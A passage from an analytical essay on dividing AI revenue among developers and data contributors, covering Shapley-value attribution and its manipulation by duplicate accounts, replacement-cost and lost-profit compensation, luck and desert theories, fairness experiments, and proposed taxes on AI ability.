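Their repair groups items that look like versions of the same thing, calculates a value for each group, and then divides the group's payment among the names in it. They tested it on an artificial task with eight providers, one of whom cheated. Adding copies under extra names multiplied the cheat's ordinary Shapley payment by 1.74. With the repair, it multiplied the payment by 0.96, so the cheat lost a little money. But a cheat who divided distinct data among three names still got 1.61 times the honest payment, because no two items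 looked alike. Stopping that requires evidence of who owns the accounts, for example from identity checks. A fee for each name would also help, because each additional name brings in less than the one before.

The grouping can also go wrong by merging unrelated works. If each group's payment is then split equally by name, a cheat with three names in a group with one honest owner takes three quarters of it. In a simulation with a 40% rate of false merges, cheating paid 2.46 times the honest amount, which is worse than with no repair. The right similarity threshold also depended on the material. Thresholds of 0.90 and above worked for photographs, but those of 0.95 and above failed for news text. A pool that covered both would have to tune the system separately for each.

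Companies could also divide their data among subsidiaries. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this a shell company attack in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, and show that it raises the expected payment when additional similar data improves the model less and less, as is usual. They propose calculating a Shapley value for each item and paying each owner the sum for its items, so that regrouping the same items doesn't change the total payment. This does not stop owners from adding copies, which count as new items. It also pays every owner as though it had already split its data into single items. If the news consisted of 1,000 interchangeable reports and L counted as a party, A and B would get $60,000 between them instead of $20 million.

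Another approach relies on records of who came first. Zheng and colleagues' method values originals before copies. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines such an order with weights for how far the system trusts each contributor. These methods protect an original author well if the records are accurate, but Burnat and Davidson point out that the priority-aware method does not itself check for cheating in the reported order or weights.

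Contributors can also manipulate their scores without copying anything. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, studied training shared among several participants and found that one could substantially raise its measured contribution by adding small batches of artificial data designed to exploit the scoring method. The model stayed as accurate as before, so the others would have had little reason to suspect anything. A collecting society that knows its members and can expel them has an advantage over an anonymous market in dealing with such manipulation, whichever formula it uses.

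### Text that a model can rewrite

Developers can now also make substitutes themselves. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studies rewrites, in which a language model turns an existing document into something like a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The researchers trained models on different mixtures of original and rewritten text, and counted the compute used for rewriting as part of the training budget.

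For general web text, the best share of rewrites in the training data rose from under 10% at the smallest budget to 32% at a budget about 3,300 times larger. For mathematics and code, it reached 100%. On 10 of 16 text collections, the model trained with 32% rewrites predicted text better than the model that wrote them, with about a tenth of the training computation. In a second experiment, the researchers had only 5 billion tokens of original text and trained the rewriting model on that text alone. For models of up to 3 billion weights, adding its rewrites still gave better results than repeating the originals.

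A developer can therefore get more out of the documents it already has, which weakens the position of anyone offering similar ones. B suffers most, since L can turn A's reports into as many versions as it likes. Human writers as a group are in a different position, because every rewrite in the study started from an existing document, and rewriting can't produce a report of an election that nobody covered. The result for mathematics and code is also less dramatic than it looks, because the rewriting model had trained on better mathematics and code than the web pages contained, and its rewrites probably passed on what it had learned from other people's work. For general web text, the fitted curve levels off at about 32%. Zheng and colleagues also cite research in which repeated training on synthetic data made models worse.

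So individual human documents seem to be getting more replaceable, but there is much less evidence that human data as a whole is becoming dispensable. The effect on payments depends on what counts as a replacement. Suppose L could generate synthetic programs that provided 30 of the 40 units of value that C's archive adds. C's leave-one-out value would fall to 10, and its Shapley value from 20 to 5. But if the generator had learned to program from C's archive, a fair test of C's value would have to remove the generator too, just as a fair test of a book's value would have to remove pirated copies. C's figures would then return to 40 and 20. A contract that ignored this would let a developer use a generator trained on a contributor's work as evidence that it no longer needed the contributor.

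### A second developer

So far we have assumed that L is indispensable. Now suppose that a rival, M, can do everything L can and customers need only one model, so the total is still 100.

| Party | Leave-one-out, L only | Leave-one-out, L and M | Shapley, L only | Shapley, L and M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 100 | 0 | 60 | 21.7 |
| M | – | 0 | – | 21.7 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
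| C | 40 | 40 | 20 | 26.7 |
| Total | 140 | 40 | 100 | 100 |

For the news, there are now two developers and two agencies, and one of each is enough, so each of the four gets a Shapley value of 15. For the code, only C is indispensable, so C gets two thirds of the 40. The contributors' total rises from 40 to 56.7, although their data has not changed.

The core is now empty. Everyone except C has a leave-one-out value of zero, so C would have to get the whole 100. But L and A could then do better by leaving and making 60 together. If L and A agree on a deal, M or B can make one of them a better offer.

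In practice, much of the gain from competition may go to customers. Two developers can train on the same data, and if they sell identical models, they will cut their prices until there is far less than 100 to divide. A contributor can avoid this by selling to only one developer. *A Marketplace for Data* leaves such effects out of its model, but gives the example of a hedge fund that would pay extra to be the only buyer of a useful dataset. C could auction an exclusive licence, and L and M would each bid up to nearly 40 for it. A and B could not do the same, because the loser of A's auction could buy from B. Competition between developers therefore helps the owner of scarce material much more than the agencies, unless the agencies sell together.

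Real developers are not perfect substitutes, but if M could earn 90 from the same data, the loss from removing L would be only 10. If L refused to pay replaceable contributors, it would have trouble explaining why it should keep 60 or 80. L could reply that it spent heavily on computers and engineers, and that this spending should count whether or not another company might have done the same. But A and B could make the same argument from cost, because they had to pay their reporters.

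## Should payment follow the costs and losses of contributors?

L and the agencies may mean different things when they argue from cost. A contributor can count the labour of making a work, the cost of supplying it for training, or the income lost when the model competes with it. For a novel, the typing comes to an estimated $150 at minimum wage, a copy to scan costs perhaps $20, and the lost royalties could be $5,000 a year, or nothing if the book is out of print. None of these amounts depends on how much the novel improves the model.

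The cost of supply is usually the smallest of a contributor's costs and losses, and a developer can pay most of it without dealing with the author. *Why are AI firms bulk buying and pulping books?* (Carolan, 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic memo described Project Panama as an effort to "destructively scan all the books in the world", and argues that companies do this because it is cheaper than paying writers. If payment covered only the cost of supply, the author would get at most the royalty on one copy. An archive that has to clear rights or document old programs would have higher supply costs.

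### The price of writing it all again

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate the cost of labour. They ask what a developer would pay people to write a collection of text as large as its training set from scratch:

cost = number of words ÷ (30 words a minute × 60) × $3.85 an hour

The wage is the median legal minimum across 167 countries. The next table applies the formula to 15 trillion tokens, the size of the training set mentioned earlier for a model with 8 billion weights. The calculation assumes that a token is about three quarters of a word.

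| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens × 0.75 | 11.25 trillion words |
| Divided by 1,800 words an hour | 6.25 billion hours |
| Multiplied by $3.85 | about $24 billion |

That is about three million people typing full time for a year.

Kandpal and Raffel made this estimate for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They compared it with the cost of training each model, which included hardware, energy and, for some models, staff. By their summary, the data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which is well above their range. The data would have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the ten companies they examined, and more than all of it for three.

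The ratio is a poor guide to what anyone is owed, because it rises whenever training gets cheaper, even if the writing hasn't changed. It also leaves out much of what a developer spends, since the method doesn't mention failed training runs. This omission probably doesn't change the result, because if developing GPT-4 had cost ten times as much as the run that produced it, the data would still have cost 30 times more than the development.

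Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose a low wage and a typing speed that leaves no time for thought. At that speed, their own paper would have taken two hours to write, but they say in a footnote that it "took considerably longer". Under their formula, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* comes to $85,560, but producing its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing, nearly 400 times as much.

Other choices make the estimate too high. The paper defines replacement cost as the cost of recreating an equally useful dataset, but calculates the cost of an equally large one, even though web text contains duplicates, spam and pages that no person wrote. It also cites research in which models trained four times on the same text lost little quality, so a quarter of the text might do nearly as well, which would cut the $24 billion to $6 billion. A developer would also be unlikely to pay $24 billion for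 new text if it could get most of the benefit from freely licensed collections, which contain up to trillions of words. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how much human effort went into a model's training data than of what that effort is worth to the developer.

### Work that readers have already paid for

Contributors made most of this effort for people other than the AI developer. A's subscribers and advertisers paid for its election reports before L copied them, and subscribers can still read them. If L also paid the full cost of the reporting, A would recover its costs twice, or six times if five developers each paid the full cost.

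Economists call a cost that serves several uses a common cost. As with Mill's scissors, no fact determines how much of it belongs to each use. L should pay at least the extra cost of supplying L, which is close to zero, and no more than it would cost L to produce equivalent reports itself. The parties need a convention to choose an amount between these limits. Dividing the cost according to the income from each use would be circular, because A's income from L is the amount in dispute.

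Kandpal and Raffel consider a similar objection. A software engineer reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, uses it to make an employer's software much faster, and gets a raise. Few people would say the engineer owes the blogger a share of the raise. The example is persuasive that learning from someone's work does not by itself create a debt, but a model can learn from millions of such posts and then answer the questions that used to bring readers to the blog.

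The argument that readers have already paid fits some work better than others. Nobody paid for most forum posts, but the people who wrote them didn't expect payment. A novelist may have spent years on a book in the hope of royalties that are mostly still to come. If a model reduces those royalties, readers will no longer cover the cost of writing the book as they were supposed to. The novelist then has a good claim based on lost income and doesn't need to charge the developer for the labour of writing.

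### Measurements of lost income

The evidence on lost income comes mainly from online freelance marketplaces. Researchers treat the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a natural experiment and compare how occupations exposed to AI fared afterward with how others did.

| Type of work | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Jobs a month | −2% |
| Writing | Monthly earnings | −5% |
| Automatable writing and coding | Job postings, compared with more manual work | −21% |
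| Image creation | Job postings | −17% |

The first two results appear in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), which adds that translators also completed fewer tasks and earned less. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports the other two, from a study by Demirci and colleagues. Job postings can fall much further than earnings because freelancers may find other work or take on larger jobs, so the 21% does not estimate lost income. A writer who used to earn $3,000 a month would lose $1,800 a year if earnings fell by the measured 5%.

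Skill seems to have offered little protection. Top-rated freelancers did no better than others, and *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites suggestive evidence that they suffered most. But the 2025 review notes that the effects on high-quality workers are not always statistically significant. However, demand rose for skilled workers in fields such as machine learning programming, while novices in the same fields lost work.

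The losses today could well be larger, since these studies began with the much weaker models of 2022 and 2023. But even a current figure would measure the effect of AI being available, not of training on a particular person's work. A translator whose texts no developer has used can lose as many clients as one whose texts are in every training set. Compensating people for their losses would therefore mean either paying some who contributed nothing or refusing some who lost just as much.

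Freelancers sell their time, so their lost earnings are weak evidence about royalties on existing books or songs. Authors worry about those royalties too. Veltman reports in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) that some consider the settlement payments small compensation for a continuing threat.

### Training first and paying for lost profits

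In "Permission to Learn" (*Network Law Review*, 28 October 2026), the economist Joshua Gans proposes a rule based entirely on losses. According to Brinsa's *Involuntary Credit* (2026), the proposal would let developers train on any material without permission. Once a model was on the market, any creator whose losses exceeded a threshold could recover lost profits, meaning what the creator would have earned had the AI never existed minus what they actually earn. Creators could no longer claim statutory damages for training copies.

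The reasoning comes from a mathematical model in Gans (2024), *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Readers value a work of quality x at anything from 0 to x. With the AI, a reader has a chance ρ of getting the same content without buying it, so is willing to pay only (1 − ρ) times as much for the original. The creator's best price is half of what the keenest reader would pay, and half the readers buy at that price:

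profit = ½ × ½(1 − ρ)x = ¼(1 − ρ)x

Without the AI, the profit would be ¼x, so the loss is ¼ρx. Gans assumes there are too many works for the developer to negotiate over, so under a right to refuse, the developer would not train on them at all.

| Rule | Works used in training | Creator's return for each unit of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Full copyright | None | ¼ |
| No copyright | All | ¼(1 − average ρ) |
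| Lost profits, no threshold | All | ¼ |

Compensation therefore gives creators the same reason to invest in quality as full copyright does, and gives the developer all the data. This holds only if the developer can pay the compensation and stay in business. With a higher threshold, creators bear more of their own losses, and their return moves towards the one in the second row.

The model also helps explain why people who learn from books don't owe the authors damages. A teacher who has read every economics textbook is unlikely to reduce the sales of any of them by much, so ρ is close to zero.

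Under this rule, payment does not depend on contribution. Suppose L's answers cost A 12 in lost subscriptions and B 8, while C loses nothing. Without a threshold, Gans's rule pays A 12, B 8 and C nothing, although the code adds 40 to L's value. An article from Bowdoin College argues that AI companies earn their profits in a separate market for prediction, not from revenue that copyright owners lose. A developer's gain from someone's work can be much larger or much smaller than that person's loss.

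For A and B, it matters that the rule compares their earnings with what they would have earned without AI. If it instead compared A's earnings with what A would have earned had L trained on everything except A's reports, there would be no difference, since L could have learned the news from B. Each agency's loss would be zero, just as its leave-one-out value is. Gans's version avoids this, but the problem returns when there are several developers, because each could say that the agency would have lost its readers to the others anyway.

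### Proving a loss and paying for the proof

In Gans's model, everyone learns each creator's loss once the AI is on sale. But a real novelist whose sales fall by 5% would struggle to show why, because sales vary by more than that from year to year. A study of thousands of freelancers can detect an average fall even if no single freelancer could prove their own. In *How should we deal with copyright and AI?*, Gans accepts that courts probably couldn't measure lost profits perfectly and asks whether they could identify the worst cases.

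Brinsa's main objection is that the novelist has to pay to prove the loss, after losing the royalties that might have covered an expert's fee. If a writer has lost $12,000 and an expert on lost sales charges $50,000, proving a valid claim costs more than the writer lost. This also weakens the incentives in Gans's model, since creators will invest less if they don't expect to collect, and developers have less reason to stop their models from reproducing people's work.

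The threshold would also leave smaller losses unpaid. Suppose it is 25% of a creator's profits. An author who would have earned $40,000 and loses 30% gets back the full $12,000, while one who loses 24%, or $9,600, gets nothing. Gans says a threshold keeps administrative costs down, but concedes that some losses would go unpaid and that smaller creators "may struggle to obtain what they are owed". If ten thousand writers each lost $1,000, their losses would total $10 million, yet perhaps none of them would have a claim worth bringing. Measuring the threshold as a share of income, which Gans mentions as a possibility, would let small creators qualify but wouldn't cover their legal costs.

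A collecting society could solve part of this problem by bringing one claim for all its members based on their average losses, which researchers can measure. This would work much like a common pool whose size depended on the harm done. However, a member who had lost nothing would receive as much as one who had lost half their income.

Brinsa also points out that a court could carry out one half of the plan by declaring training fair use, while the other half, compensation, would need an act of Congress. Creators might then lose their present claims and never get the compensation the plan promises. That risk is serious because statutory damages made the Anthropic settlement so large.

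Courts would also have to decide which losses count. In Gans's model, readers get a work's own content from the AI. A romance novelist may instead lose sales to AI-written romances that copy nothing from any particular book. Chhabria and Alsup disagreed over whether such losses, which lawyers call market dilution, count against fair use. The legal scholar Christopher Yoo argues that proving training reduced demand does not settle the matter, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026). The same dispute is now before the court in the litigation against OpenAI. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) reports that the Authors Alliance has filed a brief against the dilution theory and that 55 other outside parties have also given the court their views.

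Some economists would reject the aim of insuring creators. A study for the European Parliament (2025) argues that the economic purpose of copyright is to encourage future work, not to guarantee income from existing work. On that view, a novelist whose old books stop selling because of AI is in the same position as one whose genre has gone out of fashion. Gans can answer that people decide whether to write partly by looking at what happens to existing writers.

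### Reimbursing costs before dividing the rest

Costs can also enter the division without determining all of it. Each party first gets back what it spent, and the parties then divide only what remains. If V is the total value and cᵢ is party i's cost, then:

payment to i = cᵢ + i's share × (V − all costs)

Suppose L spends 20 on each attempt to train a model and half the attempts fail, so a successful model costs 40 on average. A and B each spend 2 on preparing their files, and C spends 6 on clearing rights and documenting programs. Costs total 50, leaving 50 to divide. If L and the contributors, bargaining as one body, split this evenly, each side gets 25. Under the contributors-only Shapley key, A and B each get 30% of the contributors' half and C gets 40%.

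| Costs reimbursed | L | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| L's costs only | 70 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| L's costs and the cost of supply | 65 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 16 |
| The same, plus lost subscriptions | 55 | 18.5 | 14.5 | 12 |

Without reimbursement, L gets 50 but keeps 10 after its costs, while the contributors keep 40. In the third row, each side keeps 25 after costs. Counting the lost subscriptions of 12 and 8 as costs, as in the last row, moves 10 from L to the contributors and makes A the best-paid of the three contributors.

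Counting the labour of making the works as a cost can leave nothing to divide. If the reports and programs cost 60 to produce, total costs would be 110, and the parties would have to share a loss of 10 on a model worth 100. If they agreed that readers had already covered nine tenths of that labour, they would count only the remaining 6, and L would get 62 and the contributors 38. The parties therefore have to settle the dispute over common costs before they can divide the value.

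The case for this method depends partly on when the parties bargain. Before L has spent anything, it can walk away and save its 40, so it will accept only a deal that covers the 40 as well as its share of the surplus. After training, L can't recover the 40 by refusing a deal, so the cost no longer affects the bargain and L gets 50. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Reimbursing costs first gives the parties roughly the deal they would have made at the start. But a developer that trained without asking chose to spend the money before it had a deal, so it has less right to complain about its weaker position.

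The Shapley value can also include L's costs, but the result depends on how the value function treats them. If L spends 40 in every group it joins, even if the data is useless, L bears the whole cost: its value after costs falls from 60 to 20, and the contributors still get 10, 10 and 20. Suppose instead that L trains a model only when it will at least cover its cost. The group of L and C is then worth nothing, because a model trained only on the code would earn just enough to pay for its training. L's value after costs rises to 30, while A and B get 6.7 each and C gets 16.7, so the contributors now bear a quarter of the 40.

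Spending on failed models affects the division as much as any other cost. If the parties count only the successful run, L's payment in the third row drops from 65 to 55, and L keeps 15 after its average spending while the contributors keep 35. If only one attempt in four succeeds, a successful model costs 80 on average, including failures, and L gets 85. This average already compensates L for its failures, so L can't also demand a larger share of the surplus for taking a risk, except to the extent that its investors need a premium for uncertain returns.

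Reimbursement also rewards waste. B gets back the 2 it spent on files that add nothing to A's, and the others would have more to share if B had stayed out. L has little reason to economise, since the contributors bear half of every extra dollar it spends. If L exaggerates its costs by 10, it gains 5. A contract could limit reimbursement to standard rates, such as the market price of computing time, and to spending that looked reasonable beforehand.

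It would also need to say when a model's account closes. If L could charge 50 of spending on its next model to this one, costs would use up the whole 100, and the contributors would get back only the 10 they spent on supplying the data.

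## Should luck affect anyone's share?

Counting L's failed training runs as a cost protects L from one kind of bad luck. Contributors depend on luck too. Suppose two illustrators draw equally well and work equally hard, but a crawler, a program that copies websites, reaches only one of their sites. If payment depends on use, only that illustrator gets paid. Luck can affect payments in at least five ways.

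| Kind of luck | Instance | Payments it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the scraped set | A crawler copies one illustrator's site and misses another's | Any payment that depends on use |
| Being first with a common idea | Two programmers publish the same short routine a week apart | Rules that value originals before copies |
| Having a talent in demand | Customers want code more than they want poems | Leave-one-out, Shapley and bargained payments |
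| Arriving late in a training run | A model reads one report after learning the same facts from another | Scores from a single run, such as In-Run Data Shapley |
| The developer's timing | A company copies the web before publishers start blocking crawlers | Any share of the developer's profits |

Luck and choice can be hard to separate. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal, 2024) gives the example of Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist who had long uploaded fantasy pictures with detailed descriptions. The descriptions made his work especially suitable for training image models, and in 2022 users noticed that the models often imitated his style. Rutkowski chose to write the descriptions, but he can hardly have foreseen that image generators would learn from them.

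### One seller chosen from several equals

A payment system can also add luck. *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets* (Joseph, Song and Chaudhury, 2026) studies a marketplace that chooses datasets for each buyer and charges for the improvement in the buyer's predictions. The marketplace divides the revenue among the sellers by contribution, usually with the Shapley value. The paper points out that different choices of datasets can bring in the same total revenue but pay the sellers very differently. For example, if several sellers offer equally valuable data and the buyer needs only one of the datasets, the marketplace may pick one and pay the other sellers nothing.

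The running example shows how large the difference can be. Here the marketplace passes the whole 100 on to the sellers.

| Data the marketplace uses | A (news) | B (news) | C (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B and C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| A, B and C | 30 | 30 | 40 |

A gets 60 in the first row and 0 in the second, and nothing about the agencies' work explains the difference. The software might have picked the name that comes first alphabetically.

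Joseph and colleagues propose guaranteeing each seller a minimum and maximising revenue subject to those guarantees. A minimum of 20 would rule out the first two rows. In large markets, the best choice is computationally hard to find, even if all buyers are alike and all sellers have the same minimum. Their faster method guarantees each seller only a fraction of the minimum, and the fraction shrinks as the number of sellers grows. They take the minimums as given and leave the problem of preventing sellers from exaggerating them to future work. Someone still has to decide what minimum is fair, which requires a view about what people can claim when luck has affected the result.

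### Contribution and effort as grounds for desert

One view is that people should get what they deserve for their qualities or actions, whatever the law or a contract gives them. If desert depends on contribution, payment should follow either leave-one-out value or the Shapley value, depending on how one measures contribution. Behrle's *Desert and Economic Interdependence* names the philosophers David Miller and Thomas Mulligan as two of this view's main defenders. Both require a fairly weak form of equal opportunity, but neither thinks that people must have chosen their talents to deserve what those talents bring them. A gifted novelist could therefore deserve more than an ordinary one who worked just as hard.

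The economist Frank Knight rejected this reasoning in his 1923 essay "The Ethics of Competition". A marginal product measures what a resource adds, but the money goes to whoever owns the resource. Knight thought people owned their abilities and property through inheritance, luck and effort, probably in that order of importance. He added that prices reflect what buyers want and can afford, which is a poor guide to ethical value. If L's customers lost interest in programming and the code's value fell from 40 to 10, C's Shapley value would fall from 20 to 5, even though the archive had not changed. Knight's objection does not rule out paying by contribution for another reason, such as directing work to where it is most useful.

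If effort makes people deserving, payment should be proportional to effort. Suppose A and B each spent 200,000 hours on their reports, and C spent 100,000 hours on its programs. Splitting a pool of 50 in proportion to hours gives A and B 20 each and C 10, whereas the contributors-only Shapley key gives A and B 15 each and C 20. Effort seems a fairer basis for pay than talent, since people have more control over it. But this rule rewards slow workers and people who labour over useless files, and nobody can check how many hours went into a million web pages. Kandpal and Raffel's estimate, which uses typing speed and minimum wages, in effect measures the length of the text.

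Effort may also depend on luck. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that nobody deserves their natural talents, or the family and social circumstances that help them develop the character to make an effort. He also thought it absurd that a person's moral worth should vary with how many others offer similar skills. Likewise, A's reporters do not become less deserving when B opens an office across the street.

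Rawls allowed inequalities that benefit the worst-off, and held that people are entitled to what fair institutions have led them to expect. His view fits a statutory pool or a tax with rules known in advance. It gives less support to an author who wants payment for a book that a developer used before such rules existed. A poor person whose work no developer used might have a better claim to public money than a rich novelist whose books were in every training set.

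### A house built by a hundred workers

Behrle argues against the contribution view without relying on luck. Behrle starts from a principle the view's defenders accept, that people can deserve something only on the basis of facts about themselves, and argues that in a complex economy the size of a person's contribution is mostly a fact about other people.

The main example is a house that multiplies whatever is placed inside it by 100. A hundred workers build it together, and it would have been finished without any one of them. Each worker then brings the wheat they can grow alone. Ninety-nine bring one bushel each, and the last brings ten. The house turns their 109 bushels into 10,900. Paying each worker their marginal product gives the last worker 1,000 bushels and the others 100 each. Behrle finds this ten-to-one ratio too unequal, because all the workers helped equally to build the house.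 Behrle roughly estimates that half the credit for each worker's contribution should go to the builders as a group.

Under the Shapley value, a worker gets credit for building because, in some orders of joining, that worker makes the group large enough to finish the house. The amount of credit depends on how many workers the house needs.

| Rule | Last worker | Each other worker |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal product | 1,000 | 100 |
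| Half of each contribution shared equally | 555 | 105 |
| Shapley value, if any 50 workers can build the house | 563 | 104 |
| Shapley value, if it takes 99 workers | 127 | 109 |

When 50 workers are needed, the Shapley value comes very close to Behrle's suggestion. Behrle's objection is therefore much stronger against leave-one-out payment than against the Shapley value.

A language model's general ability resembles the house. An article about a rare disease can add a lot to a model because the model has already learned English and basic medicine from millions of other texts. Leave-one-out payment would credit the article with the whole improvement and might give the other texts almost nothing. The same reasoning also limits the developer's claim. Removing L lowers the value by 100, but only because other people wrote the reports and programs.

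### Chosen risks and just claims

In 1981, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck from brute luck. Option luck is how a deliberate gamble turns out, as when somebody buys shares and they fall. Brute luck is how other risks turn out, as when a meteorite hits somebody. Dworkin thought that people should generally live with their option luck, but that a fair society would compensate them for bad brute luck to the extent that they would have insured against it on equal terms.

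Under this distinction, a photographer who sold training rights for $500 and turned down a share of revenue has no complaint if the model succeeds. A developer that knowingly risked its money on an early launch can keep the profit, provided it had a right to the data. An illustrator whose site the crawler missed has suffered bad brute luck. Dworkin's idea of insurance also gives a reason for equal payments within a pool. Before the marketplace picks an agency, A and B each face an even chance of 60 or nothing. If both dislike risk, they would agree to take 30 each.

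But it is often unclear which risks people chose. Furendal describes programmers who answered questions on the forum Stack Overflow under terms that made their answers the company's property. The company later sold AI developers access to the forum. Many users had agreed to the terms long before they or the company had heard of training data. They accepted that the site might profit from their answers, but they could hardly have weighed the risk that a model would learn from the answers and compete with the people who wrote them.

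Robert Nozick thought luck did not cancel a just claim. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received through voluntary transfers. Even if talents are a matter of luck, people are entitled to them and to what they earn with them. His view supports any price the parties freely agree on, so C can keep 20 or 39, however little work the archive took. It doesn't settle whether L acquired its data justly. If anyone may learn from published work, L owes A, B and C nothing. If L violated their rights, Nozick's principle of rectification requires L to make up for it.

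Nozick's remarks on patents are useful for deciding how much the luck of being first should count. He argued that someone who independently invents something already patented should be free to use and sell it. He also suggested that a patent should last roughly as long as someone else would have taken to make the discovery. By analogy, a news agency that reports a press conference ten minutes before its rivals would have a special claim for about ten minutes, while a novelist whose book nobody else would have written would have a much longer one.

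The LPE Project's *You Didn't Earn That* recounts that Nozick also challenged people who deny that wages reflect the value of work. He asked why society would then need to pay more to fill the jobs it wants done. One answer is that a high wage can attract people to useful work even if it isn't what they deserve.

### How people divide money in experiments

Economists have tested how much weight people give to choice and luck. For *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Hole and colleagues gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school about $50 each to invest. The students chose how much to invest, but a random draw decided whether their investment would double or quadruple. The researchers then paired the students and asked each to propose how to divide the pair's total income.

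Say one student invests 200 kroner that quadruple to 800, and the other invests 100 that double to 200.

| Ideal of fairness | Division of the 1,000 | Estimated share of students |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal amounts | 500 and 500 | 43.5% |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to investment | 667 and 333 | 38.1% |
| Libertarian: each keeps what they produced | 800 and 200 | 18.4% |

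More than half the students thought the investment should affect the division, but fewer than a fifth thought the random rate of return should. Choosing an investment is like a writer choosing how long to work, and the rate of return is like the amount by which a model happens to multiply the value of that work. These figures are estimates that depend on a statistical model, because students could keep money for themselves and 75 of the 96 offered less than any of the three ideals required. The researchers had to infer those students' ideals from how their offers changed between situations.

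de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, removed self-interest by asking 286 observers to divide money among other people. The observers saw how much each combination of three recipients could earn. In one version, the recipients had earned objects by answering trivia questions, and the value of a combination depended on the objects its members held. In another, they received the same objects without taking a quiz. A third version asked how three hypothetical musicians should share a fee.

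One of the games has the same structure as the news in the running example, where L needs either A or B. The table shows the average answers, scaled to total 60.

| Division | L | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Observers, earned objects | 26.6 | 17.1 | 16.3 |
| Observers, assigned objects | 27.5 | 16.7 | 15.8 |
| Observers, musicians | 32.5 | 13.4 | 14.1 |
| Shapley value | 40 | 10 | 10 |
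| Leave-one-out value | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Over all the games, the average division was close to a fixed mixture of the equal split and the Shapley value. The Shapley value had a weight of 37% in both versions with objects and 61% in the version with musicians. The divisions were almost the same whether the recipients had earned their objects or been given them. De Clippel and Rozen suggest that the observers may have treated the quiz results as luck, since they did not know how hard the questions were.

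The observers mostly respected additivity, the axiom that seemed most open to doubt, but they clearly rejected the null player axiom. In a game worth $60, they gave a recipient who added nothing to any group an average of $11.34 after the quiz and $13 when the objects were assigned. They might be less generous to somebody who brought a file of random characters to collect money. Their mixture would also work poorly with a very large number of contributors. If L had a million contributors and 63% of the money were split equally among all the parties, L would get almost nothing from that part and would keep little more than 37% of its Shapley value.

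*Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* (d'Eon and Larson, 2020) reports two more experiments, with different results. The researchers analysed answers from 75 online workers in one experiment and 74 in the other. The workers divided gold among three video game characters, and the researchers varied how much each character could earn alone. In every game of the first experiment, at least 25 workers chose an equal split. When workers didn't split the gold equally, they gave far more weight to solo earnings than the Shapley value does. In one game, one character could earn 40 alone and the others 10 each, while any pair or all three could earn 60. The Shapley value is 30, 15 and 15, but 14 workers chose roughly 40, 10 and 10.

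If people judge contribution by what each party can do alone, they could undervalue data that becomes useful only inside a model, leaving its contributors with a smaller share. But the experiments did not involve AI or copyright, and people may feel differently about work that somebody took without asking.

### What an AI company deserves

Mulligan applies the contribution view to developers in "What Do AI Companies Deserve?", published in *AI & Ethics*. He argues that AI companies do not deserve all their income, because other people supplied the public data and some of the algorithms. He concludes from a Shapley calculation that the income the companies deserve is "plausibly small".

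The result depends on who counts as a party, as it did when a chip company joined the running example. The next table instead adds outside researchers whose published methods are indispensable to the model.

| Parties other than L | L's Shapley value |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60 |
| A, B, C and one group of researchers | 38 |
| A, B, C and two groups of researchers | 28 |
| One body representing all of them | 50 |

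L never gets the full 100, so we can be fairly confident that a company deserves only part of its income. It is less clear that this part is small, because that depends on how many separate groups count as indispensable. The share also varies between companies. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017, so Google could claim credit for a design that other developers took from outside.

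Mulligan's principles may also limit what contributors can claim. In *Do People Deserve their Economic Rents?*, Mulligan examines six types of economic rent, which are roughly payments above what it takes to get somebody to supply something, and argues that people deserve none of them. C's archive already exists and costs 6 to prepare for training. If C gets 20, the extra 14 looks like rent, at least once the programs exist.

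Mulligan wants governments to redistribute the undeserved income through a tax that depends on an AI system's ability. Governments tax people's income because they cannot observe people's ability, but an income tax discourages extra work by taking part of each extra dollar. Mulligan argues that governments can observe an AI system's ability, so they could set the tax regardless of how much the company uses the system. In his model, the tax brings highly able and profitable systems down to a common level of profit. If two systems could earn 100 and 60, for example, taxes of 70 and 30 would leave 30 from each.

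The developer would then have no reason to hold back a system it had already built, since extra use would not raise the tax. But it might have little reason to spend more on building the better system. It could also try to make a system look less capable in the government's tests.

The argument for taxing the company does not show who should get the money. If people should receive what they deserve, the income that L does not deserve should presumably go to the people who supplied the missing contributions. An equal payment to every citizen would give some of that income to people who supplied nothing.

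### Dividends, commons taxes and public shares

The case for paying everyone is stronger for data that people produce without meaning to create a work. Furendal distinguishes artists' pictures from the records people leave by clicking, searching and moving around. Licensing can work for artists but is much harder for these records, because one person's data is practically worthless alone and a valid contract would require people to understand uses that nobody can yet predict. A data dividend avoids both problems by paying people as members of the public. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for one in 2019.

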